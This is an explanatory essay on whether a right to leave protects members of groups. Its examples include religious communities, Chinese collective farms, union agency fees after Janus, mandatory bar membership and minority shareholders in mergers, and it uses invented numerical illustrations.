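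Taking membership decisions away from the group has dangers too. In Lovelace's case the state set the rule, which excluded thousands of women. A state could also add members until they outnumbered the original ones, much as Macdonald hoped settlers would outnumber the Métis. A group that couldn't refuse newcomers would have little protection against this.

The Committee's test in *Lovelace* avoids some of this because it depends on how a person has lived instead of on a register. Audrey Martinez would probably have passed it, but it works less well for the next generation. If a woman loses her status and has to raise her children in a city, they may have few ties to the reserve because the rule kept them away. The longer an unjust exclusion lasts, the less evidence the excluded people have that they belong.

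A group could have wide discretion over admitting strangers, but much less over removing people who already live as members or excluding their children. Someone who challenges an exclusion should keep the protections of membership until the dispute is over, and the children of wrongly excluded people shouldn't have to prove ties that the exclusion prevented them from forming. The group could still write its own membership rules, but a body other than the one that wrote them would have to hear the challenge.

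## Is the right to leave enough to protect members?

Kukathas thinks a member who objects to a group's rules needs only the freedom to leave, not an outside body to hear the complaint. His book *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) pictures a free society as a sea of islands. Each island is a community with its own rules, which can be strict or unequal, and people may move between islands or start new ones. Norton (2021) observes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* that most liberals think freedom of association and exit are necessary for a liberal society, but Kukathas is unusual in thinking them sufficient.

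Kukathas calls the right to leave a person's "only fundamental right". According to *Challenging the Right of Exit 'Remedy'* (Fagan, 2006), he argues that nobody has the authority to make people join a group or stay in it, so anyone may reject a group's authority by leaving. On this view, the state shouldn't require groups to do more than let members leave, because many people don't think a good life has to be one they have chosen after reflection. A state that made every group raise its children to choose for themselves would impose one way of life on all of them.

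### What staying shows

The argument that the right to leave is enough depends on inferring what members value from what they do. As Weinstock (2005) describes it in *Beyond exit rights*, if nothing objectively stops a member from leaving a group that treats her harshly, and she stays, the state should conclude that she values membership more than an end to the harsh treatment. An early version appears in Plato's *Crito*, where Socrates imagines the laws of Athens arguing that he agreed to obey them by staying in the city when he could have left.

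A simple condition shows how much we can infer. Let *V* be what membership is worth to a member on the group's present terms, *O* the value of the best life available outside (the outside option), and *C* the exit cost. To avoid counting anything twice, *C* includes only what a member loses over and above the benefits of belonging. A member who knows all three and can act on them stays as long as:

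*V* ≥ *O* − *C*

The group can therefore keep a member only on terms worth at least *O* − *C* to her. Suppose life outside the cooperative would be worth €30,000 a year to Ana, one of the nine bakers. If she leaves, the cooperative keeps her €40,000 share, which comes to €4,000 a year over ten years. Her friends there would also stop speaking to her, and she would pay €8,000 a year to avoid that. The table gives the figures in thousands of euros a year.

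| | Outside option | Exit cost | Worst terms for which Ana stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving costs her nothing | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| She loses her share | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| She loses her share and her friends | 30 | 12 | 18 |
| She loses both and has little schooling | 20 | 12 | 8 |

Every €1,000 added to a baker's cost of leaving the cooperative lets the other members make her terms €1,000 worse without losing her. They may decide against it because they like her, or the law may forbid it, but the threat of her leaving no longer prevents it.

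If her terms are worth 19, Ana will leave when her exit cost is 4 and stay when it is 12. Her staying shows only that the terms are worth more to her than the 18 she would get by leaving. It doesn't show that she thinks they are fair, or that she would accept them if her exit cost were lower. Staying also can't count as acceptance because the cooperative controls part of the exit cost, and could then make her accept worse terms by raising it.

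Even if leaving is easy, the right to leave doesn't justify how a group treats those who stay. Most people are free to emigrate, but few would conclude that their government may jail the critics who remain. Green (1998), in *Rights of Exit*, asks whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no other rights. For someone who has spent a lifetime in a religious colony, leaving the colony may well be riskier than emigrating.

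Green notes that Kukathas makes an exception and would forbid groups to treat members in cruel, inhuman or degrading ways. Green finds this hard to reconcile with the rest of Kukathas's argument. The exception seems right, but it implies that a person can stay in a group without having accepted everything the group does to them.

### Who is able to leave?

Okin agreed that people must be able to leave the group they grew up in, and thought this right should override any right of the group. But in 2002 she argued that a formal right is often of little use to women. In many groups, girls get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up expecting to depend on a husband and put his family first. Less schooling leaves a woman with worse alternatives outside the group, and early marriage and children make it harder to leave, so those with the most reason to leave may be the least able to.

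The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* summarises political theorist William Galston's four conditions for a meaningful right of exit. Members must know that alternatives exist, be able to assess them, be free of brainwashing, and be equipped to take part in another way of life. Someone who has never handled money or spoken the majority's language may fail the last condition even if nobody tries to stop them from leaving.

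Fagan adds that leaving can threaten a person's sense of who they are, using an example from Sawitri Saharso's research on abused wives in Hindu communities in the Netherlands. These women had the same legal right to divorce as anyone else. But by this account, their religion forbade divorce and remarriage, their standing as adult women depended on marriage, and their parents' families would be disgraced if the women came home. One woman said she had been taught that her husband was her god.

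Kukathas replies that people's freedom depends on whether they may act on their preferences, not on what those preferences are or how they formed. This reply has some merit. Everyone's upbringing shapes what they want, and if that were enough to make a choice unfree, officials could overrule any contented believer. Kukathas returned to the subject in *Exit, freedom and gender* (2013).

But the reply works only for a woman who wants to stay. A woman who wants to leave but has no money and nowhere to sleep can't act on that wish. Kukathas considers her free to leave as long as nobody physically restrains her. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, object that a right not to be stopped isn't enough without the capability to leave. Okin's argument is strongest in this case, because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a woman's wishes are really her own.

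Giving people that capability doesn't require reforming the group. *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths* (Ben-Porath 2010) proposes making it easier for adults to enter the wider society by helping them find work and take part in civic life, much as states help immigrants. Its example is the "lost boys" of a polygamous Mormon sect, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints. Some left by choice, and the sect's leader sent others away. Many then struggled with unemployment and drugs, which may have discouraged other boys from leaving. Better support would improve members' prospects outside the group, and so could also improve the terms of membership for those who never leave.

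### Which exit costs may the state reduce?

The political philosopher Brian Barry sorted exit costs into three kinds in *Culture and Equality* (2001). Intrinsic costs are part of what leaving means, so no state can remove them. A Catholic who leaves the church, for example, loses its sacraments. Associative costs arise when other people use their own freedom, as when former friends stop inviting the leaver to dinner. The state could try to prevent this but shouldn't. External costs are penalties that the group has no right to impose, such as getting a former member sacked from a job that has nothing to do with religion. The state may prevent these or make the group pay for them.

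Refusals to associate can add up to serious harm, though. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a dominant association that ostracises one family and then anyone who refuses to join in. Each person is only choosing whom to deal with, but the family may be unable to find work or buy food. Refusing someone a livelihood should therefore count differently from refusing to have them to dinner, even if both exercise freedom of association.

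It is harder to judge whether the right to leave is enough when members would lose their property by leaving. Hutterites are Christians who live in farming colonies and hold all property in common as a religious duty. A colony in Manitoba expelled several members who had joined another church, the Radio Church of God, and they sued for a share of the colony's assets. In *Hofer v. Hofer* (1970), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the expulsions and ruled that they had no claim to a share. Esau explains in *The Judicial Resolution of Church Property Disputes* that a Hutterite who leaves or is expelled takes only their skills, unless the colony makes them a gift.

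The colony had a serious case, because its members had joined on the understanding that nobody owned a share, and a colony that had to pay every leaver in full might have to sell its land. But the lone dissenter, Justice Pigeon, argued that religious freedom includes the freedom to change one's religion, and that the colony's rules made this nearly impossible. Paying leavers enough to live on while they looked for work, but less than a full share, would have met much of this objection without threatening the colony. Company law goes further for some dissenting shareholders, who can have a court value their shares through appraisal.

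Later cases protected Hutterites more from unfair procedure than from losing everything. When the Lakeside colony expelled several members for insubordination, they refused to leave. Their pacifist church then asked a secular court to enforce the expulsion, a step that Christianity Today's *Hutterites Use Courts against Dissident* (1990) calls unprecedented. In 1992 the Supreme Court voided the expulsions because the members hadn't had adequate notice. The colony gave proper notice and expelled them again, and a Manitoba court held that they had no claim to its assets, although they had lived there all their lives.

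Large factions negotiated a share of colony assets that a few dissenters couldn't get in court. In the 1990s a leadership dispute split Manitoba's roughly one hundred colonies almost evenly. Esau reports that the two sides eventually agreed to end their lawsuits by dividing the assets of the disputed colonies in proportion to membership.

Canada's courts have since become more reluctant to review expulsions. In 2018, in a case about a man expelled from a Jehovah's Witness congregation, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that courts have no place in deciding a religious group's rules, as The Catholic Register's *Supreme court ruling a boost for religious freedom* (2018) reported. Courts can still step in when a legal right, such as a property right, is at stake, but this exception does little for a member whose group does not let individuals own anything.

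### Schooling and the choice to leave later

A group can also affect exit long before anyone thinks of leaving. Wisconsin required children to attend school until 16, but three Amish and Mennonite fathers took their children out after the eighth grade, at about 14. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court sided with the parents on grounds of religious freedom. According to a summary by Oyez Oyez Oh Yay, the Chief Justice reasoned that most Amish children grew up to be self-sufficient and law-abiding, and that nothing in the record showed a danger to their health or safety.

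That evidence mostly concerns people who stayed Amish. It bears little on a child who later wants to leave, because a farm education may prepare someone very well for Amish life but badly for any other. Justice Douglas came closer to this issue in a partial dissent. He agreed with the judgment only as to Frieda Yoder, because she was the only child who had testified about her own views. Richard Arneson and Ian Shapiro have argued that leaving school early could keep Amish children from learning what they need to take part in politics.

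At 16, Amish young people enter a period called *rumspringa*, when they may drive cars, drink and break other church rules for a year or more before deciding whether to seek baptism. Mazie (2005), in *Consenting Adults*, stresses that the church requires their express consent. Express consent is much better evidence of acceptance than merely not leaving. But they have already left school by the time they decide, and *rumspringa* does little to test whether they could earn a living outside the community.

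Mazie thinks that those who put tolerance first underestimate what a meaningful right of exit requires, while those who put autonomy first underestimate how much the state would have to intervene to provide it. Two more years of school might only slightly improve an Amish teenager's prospects outside the community. To make them as good as the prospects inside, the state might have to change the upbringing that makes someone Amish.

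### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, distinguishes two ways members can respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave, which Hirschman calls exit, or they can express dissatisfaction to the management, a higher authority or anyone who will listen, which he calls voice. Exit can weaken voice. If a state school declines, for example, the parents who care most about education may move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people most likely to fight for improvements.

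But exit can strengthen voice, because managers have more reason to listen to someone who might leave. Taylor (2017), in *Exit Left*, gives the example of a husband who knows his wife could manage a divorce because she has a shelter to go to and a good chance of finding work. He is more likely to take her complaints seriously, so she may never have to leave.

Suppose Ana's terms are worth 28 and the cooperative introduces a night shift that lowers them to 24. Her outside option is worth 30. With an exit cost of 4, she would do better by leaving, which would give her 26. If replacing her would cost the cooperative 5 and dropping the shift would cost it 3, it should drop the shift to keep her. With an exit cost of 12, leaving would give her only 18, so the other bakers know that she wouldn't carry out a threat to leave. Even if her threat were credible, the cooperative would do better to let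 her leave if it could replace her for 1.

Similar reasoning appears in arguments about whether regions may secede and whether China's farm output collapsed because peasants could no longer leave collectives.

Making exit cheaper doesn't always help the weakest members, however. Taylor argues that they may do worse at first, when only the best-placed members can afford to leave, and better once they can leave too. Suppose Clara's outside option is worth 40 and Ben's 25, and both now have terms worth 24:

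- With an exit cost of 20, neither leaves. Clara's limit is 20 and Ben's is 5, but Clara's complaints keep the terms at 24 for both.
- With an exit cost of 10, Clara leaves, because she can get 30. Ben can get only 15, so without her the cooperative can cut his terms to 15.
- With no exit cost, the cooperative has to offer Ben at least 25 to keep him, which is more than he had at the start.

A modest subsidy for leavers could therefore leave Ben worse off than no subsidy. Taylor favors lowering exit costs enough for the poorest members to benefit. He is wary of having the state strengthen members' voice directly, because officials could abuse that power. This worry is reasonable, but some exit costs can't fall to zero, so a member like Ben still needs some protection.

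### People whom exit cannot help

Young children can't assess the alternatives to their family or survive alone, so a right of exit is of little use to them. Adults who look after them may have the right but be unable to use it. If a mother can leave a sect only by leaving her children in it, she may lose more than any payment could make up for. The same can be true of someone who cares for an elderly parent.

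The right to leave gives little protection to people who have nowhere to go. Somebody whose only alternative to a degrading job is destitution can't usefully threaten to resign, and a citizen who leaves one state needs another to let them in. The right also does nothing for members whom a group wants to expel, such as the Hutterites at Lakeside who fought to stay.

Some members would harm the others by leaving. Suppose Clara is the only baker who understands the accounts and the only one who will challenge the manager. If she leaves, the others may lose both their protection and their business. She may stay for their sake on terms that are worse for her than leaving, so her staying doesn't show that she accepts those terms.

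Okin thought that women should have a real say within their groups as well as a way out. A devout Catholic woman who wants her church to give women more authority would gain nothing by leaving it. Dudek (2014), in *Krytycznie o „wyjściu"*, warns that if the state helps only those who leave, those who stay become "partial" citizens, who must give up their community to get the protection that others already have. A state can avoid this by protecting members from assault, confinement and forced marriage without first asking why they haven't left, and it doesn't have to decide who may become a priest to do so.

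## May people be forced to join a group or pay for it?

A right to leave is of little use to people whom a state has forced into a group and intends to keep there. The largest cases are the collective farms of the Soviet Union and China. Trade unions and bar associations (professional bodies for lawyers) use far less compulsion, but they raise the same question about consent.

### Collective farms

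Stalin's government began forcing peasants into collective farms in the winter of 1929–30. In March 1930 Stalin blamed local officials for using too much force, and within a few months the share of households in collectives fell from more than half to about a quarter. The government then renewed the pressure. *There Will Be Killing* (Chen and Lan, 2016) reports that the country had 30 million fewer draft animals in 1933 than in 1928, a loss of half. It cites the historian Robert Conquest's estimates that 6.5 million people died in the campaign against kulaks, the peasants whom the state classed as rich, and five million in the famine in Ukraine. The violence makes it hard to tell how much of the economic damage came from compulsory membership itself.

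China collectivized in stages and with less violence. In the early cooperatives, households received rent for the land and animals they contributed, as well as wages for their work. Between 1955 and 1957 the government moved 96% of the country's 550 million peasants into "advanced" cooperatives, which paid them only for their work. In the autumn of 1958 it began merging these into much larger communes. Grain output fell from 200 million tonnes in 1958 to 170 million in 1959 and 144 million in 1960, and a famine killed tens of millions of people.

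Lin (1990), in *Collectivization and China's Agricultural Crisis in 1959-1961*, argued that output collapsed mainly because peasants lost the right to withdraw. It is hard to check how carefully someone has weeded a field, so a collective depends on an unwritten agreement to work hard. While households could withdraw, hard-working ones could respond to shirking by going back to farming alone, and the shirkers would lose the benefits of the collective. Lin describes this as a repeated game, in which breaking the agreement has consequences in later rounds. On this account, compulsory membership turned it into a one-time game, and the agreement broke down.

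The economists Xiao-yuan Dong and Gregory Dow replied in 1993 that effort can be easier to sustain when nobody may leave. If shirking leads everyone else to shirk too, a household that can't leave has to live with the result, while one that can leave escapes to its own plot. Invented yearly payoffs, which count both income and the burden of work, show how each side could be right:

| | Everyone works | It shirks while the rest work | It farms alone | Everyone shirks |
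|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical household | 10 | 14 | 8 | 4 |
| Household that farms badly and hates the work | 10 | 14 | 8 | 11 |

Suppose the others notice shirking after a year and never cooperate again. Let δ be the value a household places today on a payoff of 1 next year, and *U* its yearly payoff after cooperation ends. It keeps working if 10/(1 − δ) ≥ 14 + δ*U*/(1 − δ), which simplifies to:

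δ ≥ (14 − 10)/(14 − *U*)

If households can leave, they all farm alone once cooperation breaks down, so *U* is 8 and both households work if δ is at least 0.67. If they can't leave, *U* is 4 for the typical household, which works if δ is at least 0.40, as Dong and Dow's argument implies. But the second household would get 11 if everyone shirked, which is more than it gets from cooperating, so it won't work at any δ below 1 unless the others can threaten to leave. Lin's argument therefore holds only if some households are like this, as may well be the case in a large collective.

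Calling the commune a one-time game is a little misleading, since its members still farmed together every year. But they could no longer respond to shirking in the same way.

Lin and Yang defend the hypothesis in *On the Causes of China's Agricultural Crisis and the Great Leap Famine*. They point out that productivity dropped suddenly in 1959 and stayed low until 1978. If the communes' size had been the problem, productivity should have recovered once the government made the much smaller production team the basic unit of farming. Bad weather is also a poor explanation for two decades of low productivity. Natural disasters hit about 15% of the sown area a year in 1959–61, and 13% in 1962–63, when output was recovering.

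Household farming returned quickly, spreading from 1% of production teams at the end of 1979 to 98% at the end of 1983, according to Sun and Chen's *Measuring the Effects of Decollectivization on China's Agricultural Growth*. Lin estimated that the change accounted for about half of agricultural growth between 1978 and 1984. A critic found that the effect disappeared when each year's harvest was compared with the previous year's adoption rate, to ensure that the cause came before the result. Sun and Chen adjust for the fact that provinces didn't adopt household farming at random, and find a larger benefit than simpler methods give. That is good evidence against collective farming but weaker evidence for Lin's explanation, because a family that keeps what it grows has a reason to work whether or not a right to withdraw would have improved the collective.

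A more basic problem is that the right to leave may not have existed in practice. Kung (1993), in *Transaction costs and peasants' choice of institutions*, argues that officials didn't respect this right before 1958 and that collectives relied on supervision all along. Chen and Lan also describe officials forcing peasants into the advanced cooperatives. If households couldn't leave in 1957, losing the right on paper in 1958 can't explain why they worked less in 1959.

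Other policies changed at the same time. The government moved workers from farms to steelmaking and construction, cut the area sown with grain, and opened communal kitchens that wasted food. It also took so much grain that many peasants were too hungry to work well. An, Li and Yang (2001), in *China's Great Leap*, used provincial data to estimate how much each factor contributed to the fall in output:

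| Factor | Share of the fall |
|---|---|
| Excessive grain procurement, through hunger | 51.7% |
| Labour, land and other resources moved out of grain farming | 28.6% |
| Communal dining | 17.5% |
| Weather | 16.2% |
| More fertilizer and irrigation, which partly offset the fall | −15.8% |

That leaves only about 2% for everything else, including the loss of exit rights. In a simpler model without hunger or steelmaking, losing those rights appeared to cut output by 6.3%, but the effect was not statistically significant in the full model. This isn't a strong test, because the full model covers 1956 to 1977, and peasants had the right, even nominally, in very few of those years. The shares also depend on the model. Li and Yang, in *The Great Leap Forward*, a later version of the study, attribute 61% of the fall to procurement and diverted resources together, compared with about 80% in the earlier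 one.

Compulsory membership may have kept productivity low for twenty years, but it is a weak explanation for the sudden collapse. The state's power over the harvest probably mattered more. Lin and Yang add that the fall in output and the famine need separate explanations, because the state guaranteed grain rations to city residents and left farmers with whatever remained after they met their quotas.

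The damage began before the communes. In an early cooperative, a draft animal earned its owner about 40 yuan a year in rent, nearly half of an able-bodied man's yearly wage of 86. The advanced cooperatives abolished the rent and bought the animals at low prices, in instalments that might never arrive, so many peasants slaughtered their animals for the meat and hide instead of selling them. Chen and Lan compared 1,600 counties, some of which started collectivizing in 1955 and others in 1956, and estimated that 12 to 15% of the animals, or 7.4 to 9.5 million, were lost. Grain output fell by 7%, mostly because productivity fell.

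Losses were larger where cooperatives were larger and each owner could therefore expect a smaller share of what the animal produced, and where more households were "middle peasants", whose property had survived the earlier land reform. Both patterns fit the explanation that owners were responding to the loss of their property. Even a reliable right to withdraw might not have saved the animals if households couldn't take their oxen when they left.

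### The free-rider problem in unions

A union negotiates pay for everyone in a workplace, including people who don't belong to it. Suppose a city employs 100 clerks and union dues are $600 a year. Each clerk's dues let the union bargain a little harder, which raises everyone's pay by $15. Each $600 payment therefore raises the clerks' combined pay by $1,500, but the clerk who makes it gets only $15 back.

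| Clerks who pay | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each non-payer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $900 | – |
| 99 | $885 | $1,485 |
| 50 | $150 | $750 |
| 30 | −$150 | $450 |

Whatever the others do, each clerk is $585 better off not paying. If they all reason this way, the union has no money and nobody gets a rise, although each would have gained $900 if everyone had paid. A compulsory fee prevents this and can leave every clerk better off.

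But not everyone who refuses to pay is a free rider. Suppose Dana, one of the clerks, would have earned a merit rise of $2,000 without a union, but the union's contract pays by seniority and gives her $1,500. She is $500 worse off under the contract, and a compulsory fee of $600 makes that $1,100. She may also object to the union's aims for reasons unrelated to her pay. If Dana and a free rider both refuse to pay, an employer who sees only the refusals can't tell them apart.

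### From *Abood* to *Janus*

US law has long let states choose between these concerns. NBER's *Impacts of Right-to-Work Laws on Unionization and Wages* explains that the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947 allowed states to pass "right-to-work" laws, under which nobody can be required to pay union dues. In other states, contracts could require workers who didn't join the union to pay an agency fee towards the cost of representing them.

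In *Abood v. Detroit Board of Education* (1977), the Supreme Court allowed such fees for public employees. It reasoned that a single, properly funded union helped keep labour relations peaceful, and that those who benefited from its bargaining should share the cost. But the union couldn't charge objectors for political causes unrelated to bargaining.

Mark Janus, a child-support specialist for the state of Illinois, paid about $45 a month to a union he hadn't joined. He thought the union's demands were bad for a state with serious money problems. In *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), the Court overruled *Abood* by five votes to four and held that public employers can't take such fees without the employee's clear consent.

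The majority reasoned that bargaining with a government over pay and pensions is speech about how to spend public money, so it rejected *Abood*'s distinction between bargaining and politics. It also denied that free riding justified the fees. A lobby for veterans may help veterans who give it nothing, but the government can't make them all pay for it. Justice Kagan replied for the dissenters that a veterans' lobby has no legal duty to represent every veteran, whereas a union that bargains for a whole workplace must represent non-members fairly. She also argued that governments often restrict what their employees say at work, so they should be able to choose a fee system that makes bargaining run smoothly.

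Kagan's distinction answers the comparison with veterans well. But it most clearly justifies a fee for services that a non-member uses, such as help with a grievance against a manager, and the majority said unions could charge for that help separately. It does less to justify making Dana pay for a contract she opposes. Still, charging for grievances wouldn't pay for the bargaining that benefits everyone, so some of the free-rider problem would remain.

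### What happened after *Janus*

Many commentators expected the decision to cripple public-sector unions. Tang (2025), who was one of them, admits in *On Unions, Resistance, and the Supreme Court* that this was wrong. An anti-union group has claimed that unions lost over a million dues-paying members, which would be more than a fifth of the total.

The best evidence on membership comes from governments' own records. *The Impact of the United States Supreme Court's Ruling in Janus* (Bagchi, 2026) uses figures from 17 state and 376 local governments in states where fees had been legal. The number of dues-paying union members fell by about 15% in three years, with three-fifths of the fall in the first year. The fall was about 22% in state governments and 10% in local governments. Teachers, police officers and firefighters left less often than other employees.

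Other figures differ partly because they measure different things. DiSalvo, in *Public Unions Money Members Since Janus v. AFSCME*, found that the share of public employees in unions stayed largely flat through 2021, but that national share includes states where *Janus* changed little because they had already banned the fees. Michigan Capitol Confidential's *5 years after Janus ruling, 22% of government employees opt out* (2023) reports an estimate by the Mackinac Center, which campaigns against compulsory fees. The 22% includes people who had never joined, so it doesn't show what share left because of *Janus*.

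Unions also worked to keep their members. The American Bar Association's *Impact of Janus on the Labor Movement* describes how AFSCME, the union in the case, had already begun talking to members one by one and making it easier to sign up. A large majority of members kept paying when they could have stopped, which the simple free-rider model doesn't predict. Loyalty, habit and pressure from colleagues probably all contributed.

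The evidence on wages conflicts. *The Workforce Consequences of Ending Mandatory Union Fees* (Bagchi, 2026) finds no change in earnings per worker in several datasets, though part-time employment fell by 6.2 to 8.4%. *Janus-Faced Consequences of Ending Agency Fees* (2026), a Princeton thesis based on a national household survey, estimates that wages fell by 2.97%. It also finds hardly any increase in free riding for five years, then a rise of about three percentage points.

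The thesis finds that wages fell almost at once, that they didn't fall more where unions were likely to lose more money, and that they fell about as much for workers without union contracts as for those with them. It explains this by proposing that governments expected unions to become politically weaker and held down pay in advance. That is possible, but the same pattern could appear if something unrelated to *Janus* slowed wage growth in those states. Bagchi's result also makes it hard to be confident that wages fell.

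Fortin, Lemieux and Lloyd (2022), in *Right-to-Work Laws, Unionization, and Wage Setting*, found that right-to-work laws lower both union membership and wages. Wages fell a lot relative to membership, which suggests that the laws may also make employers less worried that their workers will unionize. Compulsory fees can therefore help workers who don't pay them, though it's still unclear whether ending the fees in the public sector lowered anyone's pay.

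### Closed shops in Europe

A closed shop goes further than an agency fee by requiring workers to belong to a union. British Rail agreed to one in 1975 and dismissed three employees, Young, James and Webster, who refused to join. All three had started work before the agreement. In 1981 the European Court of Human Rights held that the dismissals violated their freedom of association. It found that the threat of losing one's livelihood was a very serious form of compulsion, and that the unions could have protected their members' interests without it. The court didn't rule out every closed shop.

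This left open whether a union could insist on membership from people who knew the rule when they took the job. *Sørensen and Rasmussen v. Denmark* (2006) concerned a student who lost a holiday job after refusing to join the required union, and a gardener who joined a union whose politics he disliked because he had to join to be hired. The court found violations in both cases. It held that accepting membership as a condition of employment didn't remove the compulsion, since people offered a job on those terms often have little choice.

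The European cases protect people from having to join, while *Janus* also protects them from having to pay. Under the European reasoning, an agency fee might be acceptable if the worker could stay out of the union and the fee covered only bargaining. Such a fee would still let many unions solve their free-rider problem.

### Lawyers who must join the bar

American states with a mandatory bar require lawyers to join an association and pay dues to practise. The Supreme Court upheld compulsory dues in *Lathrop v. Donohue* (1961) and *Keller v. State Bar of California* (1990). Under *Keller*, a bar can use dues to regulate the profession and improve legal services, but not to promote unrelated political causes. The Cato Institute's *Crowe v. Oregon State Bar* sets out the challengers' argument that *Janus* has undermined both decisions, because lawyers, like Mark Janus, have to pay for speech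 they may oppose.

In 2018 the Oregon State Bar published statements that criticized President Trump. According to the Goldwater Institute, which represented the lawyer Daniel Crowe and others in a lawsuit, the bar later sent objecting members about $1.12 each, their share of the publication's cost. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, still found that the bar had violated Crowe's freedom of association. A refund doesn't change the fact that a group someone must belong to has taken a political position. *Ore. Lawyer Challenges Forced Bar Membership At High Court* (Keckley, 2025) reports that the court also suggested a disclaimer might be enough to fix the problem. That remedy is modest, since readers would learn that some members may disagree, but those members would still have to belong to the bar.

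On June 30, 2025, the Supreme Court declined Crowe's request to reconsider *Keller* (SCOTUSblog, *Crowe v. State Bar of Oregon*). Right Now Oregon's *Oregon State Bar Loses First Amendment Challenge After Funding Partisan Political Advocacy* (2026) reported the final judgment against Oregon's bar. In August 2026, however, another federal appeals court, the Tenth Circuit, upheld a judgment in favour of Utah's bar. Its decision, *Pomeroy v. Utah State Bar* (2026), restates the rule that a mandatory bar is constitutional when its activities serve the state's interests in regulating lawyers and improving legal services. *Keller* therefore still stands, and a bar that loses a case over its speech can still require membership.

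### Membership, labour, money and speech

These groups compel quite different things:

| | Membership | Labour | Money or property | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese communes | Yes | Yes | Land, animals and much of the harvest | Not the main dispute |
| British Rail's closed shop | Yes, to keep the job | No | Union dues | Indirectly, through the union's campaigns |
| Agency fees before *Janus* | No | No | A fee for bargaining | Disputed: the majority counted bargaining as political speech |
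| Oregon's bar | Yes, to practise law | No | Bar dues | Yes, when the bar takes political positions |

Compelled labour is the hardest to justify, because nobody can give a person back years of work, and in China it came with control over the food people needed to live. Compelled payment is easier to defend when a group provides something that non-payers can't avoid receiving, the fee is limited to its cost, and most of those who pay want it. Agency fees come close to meeting these conditions, although Dana would still pay for something she doesn't want. Taxpayers often do too, but they can vote for the government that taxes them, whereas non-members often have no vote in the union.

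Requiring membership as well as payment needs a further reason, and for lawyers one is hard to find. The Federalist Society's *The Supreme Court Declines to Consider a Constitutional Challenge* notes that California and New York license lawyers without making them join a bar association. A state can charge lawyers for licensing and discipline and let them choose whether to join a group that also speaks on their behalf.

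## What is a minority shareholder owed when the majority merges or restructures the company?

People usually choose to become shareholders, unlike the peasants in China's communes. But a majority can merge or restructure the company over the objections of minority shareholders, who can't simply take back the money they put in.

### Why owners can't withdraw their capital

If the nine bakers turn their cooperative into an ordinary company and Ana then falls behind on her mortgage, her bank may be able to take her shares, but it can't take the company's ovens. In *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, the legal scholars Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire call this protection entity shielding. They consider it more important than its reverse, limited liability, which stops the company's creditors from taking the bakers' homes.

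The bakers could get limited liability by contract if each lender to the company agreed not to claim their homes. For entity shielding, every baker would need all their personal creditors, including future ones, to agree not to claim the company's ovens, which is hardly possible without help from the law. It also has to be clear which assets are the company's. In an early draft, Hansmann and colleagues argue that creditors and owners must be able to police the boundary between company and personal assets, and that the cost of doing so helps explain why small businesses in earlier times were rarely separate legal entities.

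Owners of an ordinary company also can't demand their part of its capital whenever they like. If Ana could, so could her bank once it held her shares, and the company might have to sell its ovens to pay her debt. Locking capital in lets a company make long-term plans and borrow against its assets.

It also leaves a minority exposed. Suppose Ben now owns 60% of the company and Ana 10%. Ben has the company sell him a building worth $200,000 for $100,000. His shares lose $60,000 in value, but he gains $100,000 on the building, so he ends up $40,000 better off at the other owners' expense. Ana loses $10,000. She can't avoid that loss by selling her shares, because a buyer will pay only for a tenth of what is left, and less if Ben looks likely to do it again.

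### The vote and what shareholders know

Delaware is the main American example because 68% of S&P 500 companies are incorporated there (Pacces 2026, *What Europe can learn from the law & economics of Delaware SB 21*). A merger there normally needs approval from the board and from the holders of a majority of the shares. Because Ben holds 60%, Ana's vote makes no difference. Delaware's judges therefore give weight to a separate vote by shareholders who have no stake in the other side of the deal, provided that vote is informed and uncoerced.

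The outcome of a shareholder lawsuit over a buyout can depend on what shareholders were told before they voted. In May 2026 the Court of Chancery, Delaware's business court, dismissed every claim over the $4.6 billion purchase of the software company KnowBe4. *Delaware Chancery Dismisses KnowBe4 Take-Private Challenge* (Halper, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) singles out the effect the court gave to an informed, uncoerced vote. Three months earlier, the same court had refused to dismiss some of the claims over the $4 billion purchase of EngageSmart. *Delaware Court Applies Entire Fairness to Take-Private* (A&O Shearman, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that shareholders voted without all the important facts.

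### A two-tier takeover

Even fully informed shareholders can face pressure to accept a bad offer. Suppose a company's shares are worth 100 each and belong to many small holders. A bidder offers 105 per share for the first 51%. Once it has control, it will force a merger that pays 50 for each remaining share. If holders try to sell more than 51%, the bidder buys the same fraction of each holder's offered shares at 105. If they try to sell less, it buys all the shares offered but can't force the merger, and the other shares stay worth 100.

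| Shares offered to the bidder | Average received by those who offer theirs | Value to those who don't |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 105 | 100 |
| 51% | 105 | 50 |
| 75% | 87.40 | 50 |
| 100% | 78.05 | 50 |

Each holder does better by selling, whatever the others do. When they all sell, they receive an average of 0.51 × 105 + 0.49 × 50 = 78.05 a share, and the bidder gains almost 22 a share without improving the company. Similarly, each clerk who withheld union dues made the best choice available, and all of them ended up worse off.

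In 1985, Mesa Petroleum bid for the oil company Unocal, offering cash for enough shares to give it a majority and debt securities for the rest. The Delaware Supreme Court allowed Unocal to defend itself by offering to buy back shares from every shareholder except Mesa.

Appraisal gives dissenting shareholders the right to have a court set the fair value of their shares, which removes most of the pressure to sell. If the court awards 100, a holder who refuses to sell gets 100 instead of 50. When everyone sells, each can seek appraisal for the shares that the bidder didn't buy at 105, so each receives an average of 0.51 × 105 + 0.49 × 100 = 102.55 per share. Shareholders still get slightly more by selling, but nobody loses by selling, and the bidder makes money only if it can raise the company's value above 102.55.

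That assumes appraisal is free. If holders net less than about 94.80 per share in the second step after legal fees and delay, their average falls below 100 again. Someone with ten such shares can gain at most 500 from appraisal, which would cover little of the cost of a lawsuit.

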